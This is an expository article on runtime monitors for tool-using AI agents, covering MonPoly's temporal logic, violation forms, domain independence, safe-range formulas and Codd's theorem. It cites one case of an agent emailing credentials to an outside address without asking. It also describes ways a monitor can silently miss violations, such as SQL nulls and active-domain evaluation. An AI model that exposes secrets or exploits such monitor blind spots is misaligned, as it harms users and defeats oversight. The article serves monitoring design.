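# Agent rules about values never seen: domain independence, safe-range formulas and what monitors can evaluate

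## Why a rule can depend on values that were never recorded

Runtime monitoring checks whether a computer system follows a stated rule. A program called a monitor reads the system's events in order, live or from a log, and reports each point where they break the rule. MonPoly, a monitor that researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere have developed for over a decade, takes its rules as logical formulas. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a study at Google in which MonPoly checked policies over two years of logs containing more than 26 billion events.

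MonPoly is now also used for AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as an email function. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran it on recorded agent runs in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. *Maris* (2025), a system that enforces privacy policies among cooperating agents, uses MonPoly to check actions before they take effect.

A typical rule for an agent is "send only to addresses the user mentioned". Real policies are similar. A clause in *RePolicy* (2026) requires clear user authorization for an external message and for its recipient, and a policy in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) limits email recipients to the people on a work list. The work list exists before the agent starts, so a program can compare each proposed recipient with it. But the addresses a user mentions accumulate during the run, so a monitor has to compare each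 send with everything that came earlier. The rule also forbids sending to any address the user did not mention. There are infinitely many of those, and most of them appear in no log.

### Events, traces and valuations

An event is a named record with data, such as send(ann). In *Maris*, a tool call becomes an event with the tool's name and arguments, and a message to three agents becomes three events, so the monitor can check each recipient separately. Kekatos and colleagues work from user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, but not the model's internal reasoning.

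A trace is the time-stamped sequence of events from one run. Three events are enough to show the whole difficulty:

| Time point | Time-stamp (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | mentioned(ann) |
| 1 | 20 | send(ann) |
| 2 | 50 | send(bob) |

The user typed Ann's address, the agent wrote to Ann, and then it wrote to Bob, whose address the user never gave. A time point is a position in the trace, while a time-stamp is a clock reading. Two time points may share a time-stamp if the clock is coarse. One time point may also hold several events, which have no order among themselves.

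The domain is the set of all values a variable may take. Here it is the set of all strings, and the trace contains two of them.

In the formula send(a), the variable a is free, so the formula is neither true nor false until a valuation assigns a value to a. At time point 2, only the valuation a = bob satisfies send(a). A quantifier binds the variable, so EXISTS a. send(a) ("there is an a such that the agent sends to a") is true at time point 2 without a valuation for a. At each time point, a monitor computes the set of valuations that satisfy its formula. If the formula has no free variables, the result is just true or false.

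### The temporal operators

MonPoly's language is metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). *SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion detection systems treat time, places it last in a short series of logics. Linear temporal logic describes the order of events, metric temporal logic adds time intervals to the operators, and MFOTL adds quantification over data values, so a formula can require two events to have the same address.

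Each operator carries an interval [x,y] of distances from the present time point, and an operator without one accepts any distance. Basin, Krstić and colleagues, in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, give the exact definitions, which come to this for formulas P and Q:

- ONCE[x,y] P holds if P held at some time point, possibly the present one, that lies between x and y units back.
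- P SINCE[x,y] Q holds if Q held at some time point between x and y units back and P has held at every time point after it, up to and including the present.
- PREV[x,y] P holds if P held at the time point directly before this one and that time point lies between x and y units back.
- EVENTUALLY[x,y] P holds if P holds at some time point, possibly the present one, that lies between x and y units ahead.
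- "Historically", which MonPoly writes PAST ALWAYS[x,y] P, holds if P held at every time point that lies between x and y units back.

On the trace, ONCE mentioned(ann) is true at all three time points. ONCE[0,30] mentioned(ann) is true at time points 0 and 1 and false at time point 2, because by then the mention is 50 seconds old.

ONCE includes the present time point. If the recording software puts a user message and a send into the same time point, ONCE mentioned(a) is true there even if the message arrived after the email had gone. A rule's author who wants the mention to come strictly first can write PREV ONCE mentioned(a).

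### From the rule to its violation form

In this language the running rule reads

ALWAYS FORALL a. (send(a) IMPLIES ONCE mentioned(a))

or "always, for all a, if the agent sends to a then the user has at some time mentioned a". It has no free variable, so it is true or false of a trace as a whole. A monitor does not evaluate it in this shape. It looks for breaches, and the formula that describes a breach follows in four steps.

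1. ALWAYS fails exactly when the formula behind it fails at some time point. The monitor visits every time point anyway, so it can drop ALWAYS and evaluate the negation of the rest at each one: NOT FORALL a. (send(a) IMPLIES ONCE mentioned(a)).
2. "Not for all" is the same as "for some, not": EXISTS a. NOT (send(a) IMPLIES ONCE mentioned(a)).
3. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part false: EXISTS a. (send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a)).
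4. Removing the quantifier leaves a free: send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a).

The last line is the violation form of the rule. Steps 2 and 3 only rephrase the rule, while step 4 removes the outer quantifier so that the monitor reports the valuation a = bob, which names the offending address. With the quantifier, it could report only that a violation occurred at time point 2. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu give this as their reason for dropping the outer "for all". Their example is a rule that no user may withdraw more than $10,000 within 30 days. When Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, MonPoly prints the time point and the pair (12000, Alice).

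The recipe also works for rules about the future, but with a delay. *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider, Basin and colleagues) uses the rule that every A event must be followed by a matching B event one or two time units later. The violation form is A(x) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[1,2] EXISTS y. B(x,y). In the paper's example trace, A(d) and A(e) both occur at time 1, a B event for d occurs at time 2, and a B event for e occurs only at time 5. The only answer is x = e at the first time point. The monitor can't report it until the third batch of events arrives, because before then a B event for e could still have come in time.

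Agent rules have the same structure. Kekatos and colleagues monitor one formula whose violation form is send(r) AND NOT ONCE known_contact(r), where known_contact(r) means that an earlier tool result listed the address r in a directory field such as "from" or "participants". This rule differs from the running rule only in where the permitted addresses come from.

### An infinite part inside a finite whole

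MonPoly evaluates a formula from its smallest parts outwards and stores the answer to each part as a finite table. For the violation form the answers on the three-event trace are these:

| Formula | Time point 0 | Time point 1 | Time point 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| send(a) | none | ann | bob |
| ONCE mentioned(a) | ann | ann | ann |
| NOT ONCE mentioned(a) | every string except ann | every string except ann | every string except ann |
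| send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a) | none | none | bob |

In the third row, NOT ONCE mentioned(a) is true of bob, but it is also true of carl, of an address nobody has registered, and of a string of forty commas. No table with finitely many rows can hold all these values, and a longer log would not help. Schneider and colleagues make this point for NOT A(x), which has infinitely many satisfying valuations at every position, whatever the trace contains. *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables* (Huerta y Munive, 2022) states the general result that, over an infinite domain, if a formula has a finite table, its negation has an infinite one.

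The fourth row, however, must be finite, because anything that satisfies the whole formula also satisfies send(a), and at any time point the agent has sent to only finitely many addresses. A monitor can therefore start with the recorded sends and remove those with a mention, without computing the third row. Database theorists call a formula domain independent if its answer stays the same when values absent from the data are added to or removed from the domain. The violation form is domain independent, but its negated half alone is not.

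So a formula can contain negation as long as some positive part of it supplies the candidate values. This is also why a monitor checks for breaches instead of listing the values that comply. At time point 2, every string except bob satisfies the condition send(a) IMPLIES ONCE mentioned(a) with a free, nearly all of them because the agent sent them nothing. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu show that MonPoly rejects the withdrawal rule when it is entered without the negation, because infinitely many pairs of a sum and a user satisfy it at each time point.

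An operator's definition can also contain a negation. Logicians define "historically P", written here as PAST ALWAYS P, as NOT ONCE NOT P. The formula PAST ALWAYS mentioned(a) is true of the addresses that the user has mentioned at every time point so far. On the trace, only ann satisfies it at time point 0, and nobody does afterwards. But the definition contains NOT mentioned(a), whose table is infinite. With some intervals, the answer is infinite too. PAST ALWAYS[10,20] mentioned(a) is true of every string at time point 0, because no time point lies 10 to 20 seconds back and a condition on no time points holds trivially. VeriMon, a monitor for much the same language whose algorithm Schneider and colleagues proved correct with a proof assistant, rejected "historically" whenever its formula had free variables. Huerta y Munive set out to relax that restriction.

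### Three meanings of "safe"

The literature on monitors uses "safe" and "safety" in three largely unrelated senses. It calls some formulas "safe", some properties "safety properties" and, when it discusses agents, some systems "safe".

A formula is safe if a monitor can be sure of storing its answer in finite tables. The test for this checks only the formula's syntax, not whether the behavior it describes is harmful. For example, send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a) is safe, but NOT ONCE mentioned(a) is unsafe. VeriMon's code calls its test "safe-formula", and Huerta y Munive warns readers not to confuse it with a safety property.

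A safety property is a requirement whose violation can be detected after finitely many steps and cannot be undone. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property P as a set of infinite executions and calls it a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. The running rule is a safety property because send(bob) at time point 2 violates it, and a later mention of Bob changes nothing. Liveness properties instead require something good to happen eventually, with no deadline. For example, no finite log can prove a violation of "Every address the user mentions eventually gets an email", because the agent may still send the missing email later.

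Neither of the two notions implies the other. The useless rule ALWAYS FORALL a. ONCE mentioned(a), "the user has mentioned every address", is a safety property because every trace breaks it irreparably at the first time point. But its violation form is NOT ONCE mentioned(a), the unsafe formula from the table. In the liveness example, the violation form is mentioned(a) AND NOT EVENTUALLY send(a). Its answer is always finite because it can contain only mentioned addresses, yet the property is not a safety property. MonPoly also rejects this formula, but for a different reason, which is that EVENTUALLY needs an upper time limit. "Monitorable", the usual word for a formula that such a tool accepts, therefore combines a condition on tables with a condition on time. Basin and colleagues caution in their retrospective that the word has other meanings elsewhere in the field.

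An agent is safe if it does no serious harm, and obeying a rule does not guarantee that. *RePolicy* describes a case where a user asks an agent to help a colleague get access to a staging database, and the agent emails the credentials to an outside contractor's address without asking. The running rule catches this because the user never mentioned the address. If the user had typed it in an earlier message, the agent would have obeyed the rule and the credentials would be just as exposed. *RePolicy* has a separate clause that forbids disclosing secrets without explicit confirmation. Breaking the rule can also be harmless. If the user writes "email my brother" and the agent finds Bob in the address book, send(bob) violates the rule but does what the user wanted. According to Kekatos and colleagues, this kind of monitoring cannot judge policies that depend on what free text means, such as whether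 a message's advice is dangerous, however well the formula is written.

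## Domain independence

The answer to a formula depends on the recorded data and on the domain. The data determine which events occurred. The domain supplies the values that free variables can take and that EXISTS and FORALL range over. Temporal operators only move between time points, so a single time point is enough to show the domain's effect.

### The definition

The active domain consists of the constants in a formula and the values in the recorded events that the formula refers to. It is finite because the formula and the record are finite. Raszyk, Basin and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Evaluation of Arbitrary Relational Calculus Queries*, define domain independence for the relational calculus, which is first-order logic used as a database query language, or roughly MFOTL without its temporal operators. In their definition, a formula Q is domain independent if, for all finite data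 I and all domains D and E that contain the active domain,

answer(Q, I, D) = answer(Q, I, E).

The events are the same in both cases, and the domains differ only in their other values. Q is domain dependent if its answers differ for even one such pair of domains.

Suppose that a time point holds two events, mentioned(ann) and approved(bob), where "approved" means that an administrator has cleared the address. The second domain in this table has one more address than the first:

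| Formula | Answer over {ann, bob} | Answer over {ann, bob, carl} |
|---|---|---|
| NOT mentioned(a) | bob | bob, carl |
| mentioned(a) OR approved(b) | (ann, ann), (ann, bob), (bob, bob) | the same three pairs, (ann, carl) and (carl, bob) |
| approved(a) AND NOT mentioned(a) | bob | bob |

Adding Carl to the domain changes the first two answers, even though no event involves him. The first formula is the familiar case of a bare negation. The second contains no negation, but its left half is true whenever a = ann, so b can then take any value in the domain. Likewise, a can take any value when b = bob. A domain of n values therefore gives 2n − 1 pairs, and an infinite domain gives infinitely many. A developer could easily write such a formula by using OR to join the violation forms of two rules, one about a recipient and one about a file.

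J. L. Kuhns, who worked on a question-answering system at the RAND Corporation, came across the same two cases in the 1960s. In *Logical Aspects of Question-Answering by Computer* (1969), Kuhns treats identifying "unreasonable" questions as a key issue. One of his examples, which DiPaola (1971) quotes in *The Solvability of the Decision Problem for Classes of Proper Formulas*, is "Who did not write Meaning and Necessity?" The computer would have to list every name in its dictionary except that of Rudolf Carnap, who wrote the book. Another example asks for pairs x and y such that x or y wrote the book, and any pair that includes Carnap qualifies.

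Kuhns called a formula "definite" if its answer stays the same when the domain gains one new value that occurs in no recorded fact. This must hold for all finite data and all finite domains, so adding any finite number of such values, one at a time, also leaves the answer unchanged.

### Finite answers are not enough

A domain-independent formula always has a finite answer, because its answer over an infinite domain equals its answer over the active domain, where only finitely many valuations exist. The converse fails in several ways.

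Nutt (2013), in *First-order Query Languages*, gives the query person(x) AND FORALL y. loves(x, y), which returns the persons who love everyone. In his data, Fred and Mary are persons, and Fred loves himself and Mary. Over the domain {Fred, Mary}, the answer is Fred. If the domain contains any third value, the answer is empty, because Fred does not love that value. The answer is always finite, since it contains only recorded persons, but it depends on which other values are in the domain.

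A formula's answer can change as the domain grows and then change back. Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu construct an example in *Adding Negation*, a chapter of their textbook *Foundations of Databases* (1995). Adapted to mentions, the formula is "a was mentioned, and exactly one value in the domain was not". If the user mentioned Ann and Bob, the answer over {ann, bob} is empty. Adding Carl to the domain changes the answer to Ann and Bob. Adding a fourth address makes it empty again, and it stays empty for every larger domain. A developer who compared the answers over two large domains would therefore not discover that the formula depends on the domain.

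A closed formula, which has no free variables, can be domain dependent even though it returns only true or false and the size of its answer is never a problem. An example is EXISTS a. NOT mentioned(a), "some address was not mentioned". If the user mentioned only Ann, it is false over {ann} and true over {ann, bob}. Over an infinite domain it is always true, because a finite log can't contain every address, so a monitor whose domain is the set of all strings could replace it with TRUE. The formula is domain dependent only because the definition also compares finite domains.

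The opposite surprise is a formula that looks hopeless and is domain independent:

NOT mentioned(a) AND (EXISTS b. flagged(b) AND NOT flagged(b))

This formula is domain independent even though nothing in it limits a to recorded values. No address can be both flagged and not flagged, so the second half is false and the answer is empty over every domain. Because domain independence depends on what a formula means, a reader has to notice the contradiction to see that the formula has this property.

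### The suspicious brands

Useful formulas can also be domain independent as a whole and domain dependent in part. The violation form send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a) is a simple case. Raszyk and colleagues use a harder one. A shop records its brands, the products of each brand, and reviews in which a user gives a product a score. A brand is suspicious if some user gave all its products the same score:

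brand(b) AND EXISTS u, s. FORALL p. (product(b, p) IMPLIES review(p, u, s))

An agent rule could have the same form. For example, a rule could flag a folder if some outside address has received every file in it.

The part after the first AND is domain dependent. If b has no products, the implication is true for every p, so the whole part is true of b. This applies to a brand that has not launched anything yet, but equally to Ann's address and to a string of forty commas. The condition brand(b) removes these strays and makes the complete query domain independent. (If the query also returned the users, it would lose this property.)

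The variables u and s cause a further difficulty. Nothing outside the implication says where their values should come from, so a program that works with finite tables needs a source of candidates. Raszyk and colleagues give a solution that runs as follows:

1. Take every pair of a user and a score that occurs together in some review, and combine each pair with every brand.
2. Combine the same pairs with every product and its brand. Then apply an antijoin, which keeps the rows of one table that have no match in another, to remove the rows where that user did give that product that score. Each remaining row contains a brand, a user and a score for which at least one product lacks the required review.
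3. Subtract these combinations of brand, user and score from those in step 1, and keep the brands that are left.
4. Add the brands that have no products, because step 3 misses them if the shop has no reviews at all.

All four steps use finite tables, although one part of the original formula has an infinite answer. Raszyk and colleagues remark that only the best students in an undergraduate database course would find this solution. The formula is close to the English description, so it would be useful to have a program that translates it into these steps.

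### Codd's theorem

Edgar Codd, who invented the relational model of databases, proved in 1972 that such a translation exists for every domain-independent formula. His relational algebra builds tables from other tables with five basic operations: union, difference, product (every row of one table combined with every row of another), selection of rows and projection onto columns. In its modern form, Codd's theorem is that the algebra and the domain-independent formulas of the relational calculus express the same queries.

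Codd's theorem needs the qualification "domain-independent". The theorem is often shortened to the claim that relational algebra and relational calculus are equivalent. Badia, Kolaitis and Noguera (2025) point out in *Codd's Theorem for Databases over Semirings* that this claim is false if read literally, because a formula with unrestricted negation can define an infinite relation. Codd knew this and proved his theorem for a restricted class of formulas. The syntax of that class was convoluted, and textbooks now use domain independence instead.

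By the theorem, if a rule's violation form is domain independent, a monitor can compute its answer at each time point with a few standard table operations and needs no special representation for infinite sets. If the form is domain dependent, no combination of these operations can compute it, because their results never depend on values outside the tables. *Completeness of Relational Algebra via Cylindric Algebra* (Laštovička, 2026) gives the negation of a single relation, such as NOT mentioned(a), as an example of a formula with no equivalent in relational algebra.

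The theorem concerns a single database state, so a monitor has to add operations for time. ONCE is easy to handle because the table for ONCE mentioned(a) is the union of all the tables for mentioned(a) so far.

An implementer who sends the translated query to an SQL database has to watch for null, SQL's marker for a missing value. *Relational Algebra and Calculus with SQL Null Values* (Franconi and Tessaris, 2022) extends Codd's theorem to tables with nulls, but the extension requires a different logic because in SQL a comparison with null is "unknown" rather than true or false. Suppose a developer writes the running rule as a search for sends whose address is NOT IN the table of mentioned addresses, and one row of this table contains a null. The test for Bob's address is then unknown, and SQL returns only rows for which the test is true, so the query finds no violations for Bob or anyone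 else.

### Evaluating over the active domain

The textbook proof of Codd's theorem suggests the objection that we could let every variable range over only the active domain. Because the active domain is finite, every formula would then have a finite answer, and there would be no need to determine which formulas are domain independent.

*Adding Negation* shows how to carry this out. An algebra expression first collects the active domain in a one-column table. The translation then works through the formula from its smallest parts up. For a negation with k free variables, it forms all combinations of k active values and subtracts the table of the negated part. For an OR whose sides have different variables, it pads each side with active values in the missing columns. For mentioned(a) OR approved(b) and the two events in the table, the result is the three pairs over {ann, bob}.

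Evaluating a domain-independent formula over the active domain gives the correct result, because the formula has the same answer over every domain covered by the definition, and the active domain is one of them.

Evaluation over the active domain can produce very large tables. If a log contains 100,000 different values, which is not many once subject lines, file names and message texts count, the monitor builds a table of nearly 100,000 rows to evaluate a negated event with one argument. It does this even if the agent has sent only one email and a single lookup would give the answer. A negated event with two arguments needs about ten billion rows, and one with three needs 10^15. In the brands query, the candidates for "user and score" would include every pair of product names. Raszyk and colleagues therefore take their candidates from the recorded reviews, and they judge that evaluation over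 the active domain makes queries impractical.

For a domain-dependent formula, the method returns a finite table that answers a different question, and it gives no warning. Take a rule that lets an agent post to a public list only when the user has approved every address: FORALL b. approved(b). Over the set of all strings, this condition is never true, and a reader would probably conclude that the rule's author had made a mistake. Over the active domain, it becomes true as soon as the user approves Ann, if Ann's address is the only value in the log. If the active domain covers the whole log, as it does in *Adding Negation*, an email with the subject line "Hello" makes the condition false again, because nobody has approved "Hello" as an address.

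A live monitor has an additional problem, because its active domain grows. On the three-event trace, the log at time point 0 contains only Ann's address, so NOT ONCE mentioned(a) has no answer there. Two events later, the log also contains Bob's address, and if the monitor evaluates time point 0 again, the answer is Bob's address. A later event has changed an earlier verdict even though the formula has no future operators, which cannot happen with a domain-independent formula.

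Giving each variable a type only partly repairs the method. If a ranges only over the addresses in the company directory, NOT mentioned(a) returns a sensible list, the colleagues whom the user has not mentioned. *Adding Negation* finds this approach not entirely satisfactory because the answer still depends on exactly what the type contains. The list would change whenever the company hired someone, and the log would not show why. It is better to record the directory as data. The formula in_directory(a) AND NOT mentioned(a) is domain independent, and anyone who doubts its answer can look up the directory that the monitor used.

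Another repair keeps the intended meaning but makes evaluation slower. As Raszyk and colleagues recount, Ailamazyan and colleagues proved in 1986 that a program can evaluate any formula as if over an infinite domain by adding a few fresh values to the active domain, with the number depending only on the formula. This works because all unrecorded values behave alike. No event holds of them, and a formula can only compare them for equality. A closed formula with k quantifiers therefore has the same truth value over k unrecorded values as over infinitely many. For FORALL b. approved(b), one fresh value is enough to make the condition false, as intended. The added values make the tables even larger than before.

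### Why no algorithm can decide it

A monitor could avoid the silent errors by checking each formula for domain independence before it starts, but no program can do this check correctly for every formula. The proof uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. As *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* (2023) states it, no algorithm decides whether a closed first-order formula has a finite model, which is a finite domain with relations on it that make the formula true.

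The theorem holds because formulas can describe other undecidable problems. *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (Kirst and Larchey-Wendling, 2021) starts from the Post correspondence problem. Each domino in a given set has one string on top and one below, and the problem is to decide whether some row of these dominoes, with repeats allowed, spells the same text along the top and the bottom. No algorithm solves this problem in general. A chain of translations turns each set of dominoes into a formula that has a finite model exactly when such a row exists. A proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof, has checked the whole argument.

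Laštovička gives a short way from there to domain independence. Let F be any closed formula that does not refer to mentions, and consider

F AND NOT mentioned(a).

Suppose first that F has no finite model. Then F is false over every finite domain. It is also false over every infinite domain with finite data, since a few unrecorded values have the same effect as infinitely many. The combined formula has an empty answer over all these domains, so it is domain independent.

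Now suppose that F does have a finite model. We keep its domain and events and use a log that contains no mentions. F is true and NOT mentioned(a) holds for every value, so the answer is the entire domain. Adding one new value to the domain changes the answer. If F stays true, as "some address is flagged" does, the answer gains the new value. If F becomes false, as "every address is flagged" does, the answer becomes empty. The combined formula is therefore domain dependent.

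So the combined formula is domain independent exactly if F has no finite model. An algorithm that decided domain independence would therefore also decide whether a formula has a finite model, and Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can do this. The formula about an address that is both flagged and not flagged is an instance of this construction in which F is obviously contradictory, but no program can recognize every F that lacks a finite model.

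The original proof predates most of the terminology. Di Paola showed in *The recursive unsolvability of the decision problem* (1969), two years before his RAND report, that no algorithm recognizes Kuhns's definite formulas. Raszyk and colleagues credit the result to him and to Vardi's *The Decision Problem for Database Dependencies* (1981).

Nutt shows that it is also undecidable whether a formula has only finite answers over an infinite domain. The proof adds a relation that lists the members of a finite domain and restricts every quantifier in F to that list. Over an infinite domain, the restricted formula then behaves as F does over the finite one. The restricted formula combined with NOT mentioned(a) has an infinite answer for some log exactly if F has a finite model.

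A program can confirm that a formula is domain dependent by trying larger and larger sets of data and domains until two answers differ, but no such search can confirm domain independence. DiPaola's report restates the theorem in a stronger form, that no procedure can list all the definite formulas that have free variables. Any test that never accepts a domain-dependent formula must therefore reject some domain-independent ones, however much it is improved.

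Kirst and Larchey-Wendling prove that the existence of finite models is decidable if every relation has at most one argument, so the reduction fails for formulas whose relations each apply to a single address. This result helps little with agent rules, because a realistic send event has a recipient, a subject and a text. Even mentioned(a) has the time point as a kind of second argument when a formula contains ONCE.

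Kuhns instead restricted the parts of a formula, calling a formula "proper" if it and all its parts are definite. DiPaola proved that an algorithm can recognize the proper formulas built with NOT, AND, OR, IMPLIES and EXISTS. This is close to what a monitor needs if it stores a finite table for every part. But a proper formula can apply NOT only to a part without free variables, which excludes send(a) AND NOT ONCE mentioned(a) and nearly every other violation form. Kuhns particularly emphasized a version in which "but not" is a single operator. In that version, both parts of "send(a) but not ONCE mentioned(a)" are definite, and the negation doesn't need an infinite table of its own. Whether there was an algorithm for that version was still an open question in 1971.

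## Safe-range formulas

Since no program can decide domain independence, database theorists looked for conditions on a formula's syntax that guarantee it. Codd's restricted formulas were an early example. Badia and colleagues mention extensive later work on richer classes, and *Adding Negation* calls its own class "safe-range" and lists six others. Roughly, a formula is safe-range if its syntax shows that every variable can take only recorded values or constants. A program can check this, and the check never accepts a domain-dependent formula.

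The safe-range test covers formulas without temporal operators, and monitors add further conditions for formulas that have them. At a single time point, ONCE mentioned(a) behaves like an event whose table contains all the mentions so far. The violation form of the running rule can therefore be written here without ONCE, as send(a) AND NOT mentioned(a).

### The normal form

The test uses a crude rule for negation: a negated part restricts no variable. If a program applied this rule directly to NOT (send(a) IMPLIES mentioned(a)), it would find nothing that restricts a. But this formula means the same as send(a) AND NOT mentioned(a), where send(a) clearly restricts it. *Adding Negation* therefore first puts the formula into a normal form, in five steps:

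1. Rename variables so that no two quantifiers use the same name and no name is both free and bound.
2. Replace FORALL x. P by NOT EXISTS x. NOT P.
3. Replace P IMPLIES Q by NOT P OR Q.
4. Push negations inwards. NOT NOT P becomes P, NOT (P OR Q) becomes NOT P AND NOT Q, and NOT (P AND Q) becomes NOT P OR NOT Q. At the end, every NOT stands directly before an event, an equality or EXISTS.
5. Merge nested operators of the same kind, so that P AND (Q AND R) becomes one conjunction with three parts.

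None of these steps changes the formula's answer over any domain, so the normal form is domain independent exactly if the original is.

For NOT (send(a) IMPLIES mentioned(a)), step 3 gives NOT (NOT send(a) OR mentioned(a)), and step 4 gives send(a) AND NOT mentioned(a). A formula with FORALL takes a little longer. Suppose that a developer wants to find emails to people who already have every file in a project:

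send(a) AND FORALL f. (file(f) IMPLIES shared(a, f))

Step 2 turns the second half into NOT EXISTS f. NOT (file(f) IMPLIES shared(a, f)). After steps 3 and 4, the whole formula is

send(a) AND NOT EXISTS f. (file(f) AND NOT shared(a, f)),

or "the agent sends to a, and there is no file that a lacks".

### The range-restriction rules

A variable is range-restricted in a formula if the formula can be true only when the variable's value lies in the active domain. The test computes a set of such variables for each part of the normal form, from the smallest parts upwards:

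| Form of the part | Range-restricted variables |
|---|---|
| An event, such as shared(a, f) | all variables in the event |
| x = ann, or any other constant | x |
| P AND Q | those of P together with those of Q |
| P AND x = y | those of P, plus both x and y if P restricts at least one of them |
| P OR Q | only those that both P and Q restrict |
| NOT P | none |
| EXISTS x. P | those of P except x; if P does not restrict x, the test fails |

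AND takes the union of its parts' restricted variables, because both parts have to be true and a restriction in either one holds for the whole. OR takes the intersection, because either side may be the only true one. An equality x = y is true of infinitely many pairs, so it restricts neither variable by itself, but if one is already restricted, the other becomes restricted too. For flagged(x) AND x = y AND y = z, a program applies this rule until nothing changes and finds all three variables restricted.

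A formula is safe-range if the test doesn't fail at any quantifier and all free variables of the normal form are range-restricted.

A formula fails the safe-range test if any quantifier in it fails, even one under a NOT. For example, FORALL b. approved(b), "the user has approved every address", has the normal form NOT EXISTS b. NOT approved(b), in which NOT approved(b) doesn't restrict b. The complete formula has no free variables, so it would pass if the outer NOT could cancel the failure. It shouldn't pass, because its truth depends on which unrecorded addresses are in the domain.

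A developer can check the most common kind of FORALL without converting it to the normal form. *Adding Negation* shows that FORALL x. (P IMPLIES Q) causes no failure if P restricts x and neither P nor Q contains a failure. In the example with the project files, file(f) restricts f, so the quantifier is acceptable. FORALL itself restricts no free variable, so the formula also needs send(a).

Such a condition is easy to forget. *Adding Negation* gives a query for the movies whose actors have all worked under Hitchcock's direction. Without the condition that t is the title of a movie, the query also returns every string that is not a title, because such a string has no actors who could violate the requirement. The test rejects the shortened query because nothing restricts t.

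### The test on three formulas

For the running violation form, send(a) AND NOT mentioned(a), the computation has four lines:

| Part | Range-restricted variables |
|---|---|
| send(a) | a |
| mentioned(a) | a |
| NOT mentioned(a) | none |
| send(a) AND NOT mentioned(a) | a |

The formula is safe-range because its only free variable, a, is range-restricted. The event send(a) is the guard, the positive part of the formula that restricts the variable under the negation.

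*Verified Rewriting of MFOTL Formulas* (Tirore, 2020) discusses the formula R(x, y) AND (NOT P(x) OR Q(y)). In a rule for agents, R(x, y) could mean "address x received file y", P(x) "x belongs to a colleague" and Q(y) "y is secret". The formula then matches every case where a file went to an outsider or a secret file went to anyone.

| Part | Range-restricted variables |
|---|---|
| R(x, y) | x, y |
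| P(x) | x |
| NOT P(x) | none |
| Q(y) | y |
| NOT P(x) OR Q(y) | none |
| R(x, y) AND (NOT P(x) OR Q(y)) | x, y |

The part in parentheses restricts nothing, but R(x, y) restricts both variables, so this formula also passes.

The formula mentioned(a) OR approved(b) fails:

| Part | Range-restricted variables |
|---|---|
| mentioned(a) | a |
| approved(b) | b |
| mentioned(a) OR approved(b) | none |

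Neither free variable is restricted, and the formula is indeed domain dependent. If the author meant the same address on both sides, mentioned(a) OR approved(a) is safe-range. If the author meant two different addresses, an event that contains both can serve as a guard, as R(x, y) does in Tirore's formula.

### Why every safe-range formula is domain independent

Let A be the active domain of a formula in normal form. Two facts hold for every part P in which the test has found no failure:

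1. If a valuation satisfies P over a domain that contains A, it gives every range-restricted variable of P a value in A.
2. Whether a valuation satisfies P does not depend on the domain, provided that the domain contains A and the valuation's own values.

The proof goes from the smallest parts of the formula upwards. For fact 1, an event is true only of recorded values, and a constant in the formula belongs to A by definition. If P AND Q is true, both parts are true, so the variables that either part restricts have values in A. If one part is x = y, the two variables have the same value, so if one value is in A, the other is too. If P OR Q is true, at least one side is true, so the variables that both sides restrict have values in A. NOT P restricts no variables, so there is nothing to prove. EXISTS x. P is true only if P is true for some value of x, so the other restricted variables of P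 still have values in A.

Fact 2 needs an argument only for EXISTS, because no other operator uses the domain. Suppose that EXISTS x. P is true over a domain D because the value d makes P true. The test did not fail, so P restricts x, and d lies in A by fact 1. Any other domain E that contains A also contains d, and d makes P true over E as well, by fact 2 for the smaller part P.

All free variables of a complete safe-range formula are range-restricted, so any valuation in its answer over D uses only values from A. Since E also contains these values, the valuation satisfies the formula over E by fact 2. The same argument works from E to D, so the two answers are equal and the formula is domain independent.

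*Adding Negation* reaches this result by translating safe-range formulas into relational algebra, whose results never depend on the domain. Raszyk and colleagues prove a more specific version of fact 1. For each range-restricted variable, a program can read off from the formula a set of "generators", which are simple conditions such as send(a) or EXISTS f. shared(a, f). Every valuation in the answer satisfies at least one of them, so the generators identify the tables that contain the candidate values. The generator is send(a) for the running violation form, while mentioned(a) OR approved(a) has two, mentioned(a) and approved(a). In *Making Arbitrary Relational Calculus Queries Safe-Range*, Raszyk and Traytel (2022) verified this lemma with the proof assistant Isabelle.

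### Every domain-independent formula has a safe-range equivalent

The test rejects some domain-independent formulas. One of them is the contradictory formula from the discussion of domain independence:

NOT mentioned(a) AND (EXISTS b. flagged(b) AND NOT flagged(b))

Its answer is always empty, but nothing in it restricts a. The shorter formula flagged(a) AND NOT flagged(a) also has an empty answer over every domain, and it is safe-range. More generally, every domain-independent formula is equivalent to some safe-range formula. A developer who uses only safe-range formulas can therefore still express every rule that a domain-independent formula can, although some ways of writing those rules are not allowed.

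The proof describes the active domain by a formula. Suppose that F refers to the events mentioned(x) and sent(x, y) and to the constant ann. Then a value x belongs to the active domain exactly if it satisfies

active(x) = mentioned(x) OR (EXISTS y. sent(x, y)) OR (EXISTS y. sent(y, x)) OR x = ann.

All four alternatives restrict x, so active(x) can guard any variable. After putting F into normal form, we replace every EXISTS x. P with EXISTS x. (active(x) AND P) and conjoin active(a) to the whole formula for every free variable a. The resulting formula is safe-range, and over any domain it has the same answer as F over the active domain. If F is domain independent, F also has this answer over every domain, so the two formulas are equivalent.

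Codd's theorem offers another route, because *Adding Negation* also gives a translation from relational algebra back into formulas, and every formula it produces is safe-range. A union becomes OR, a difference becomes AND NOT, a product becomes AND, a selection adds equalities, and a projection becomes EXISTS.

It may seem that a program could now repair any formula that fails the test. A program can indeed carry out the construction with active(x), but it can do so for every formula, including the domain-dependent ones. For NOT mentioned(a), the formula active(a) is just mentioned(a), so the program would return

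mentioned(a) AND NOT mentioned(a).

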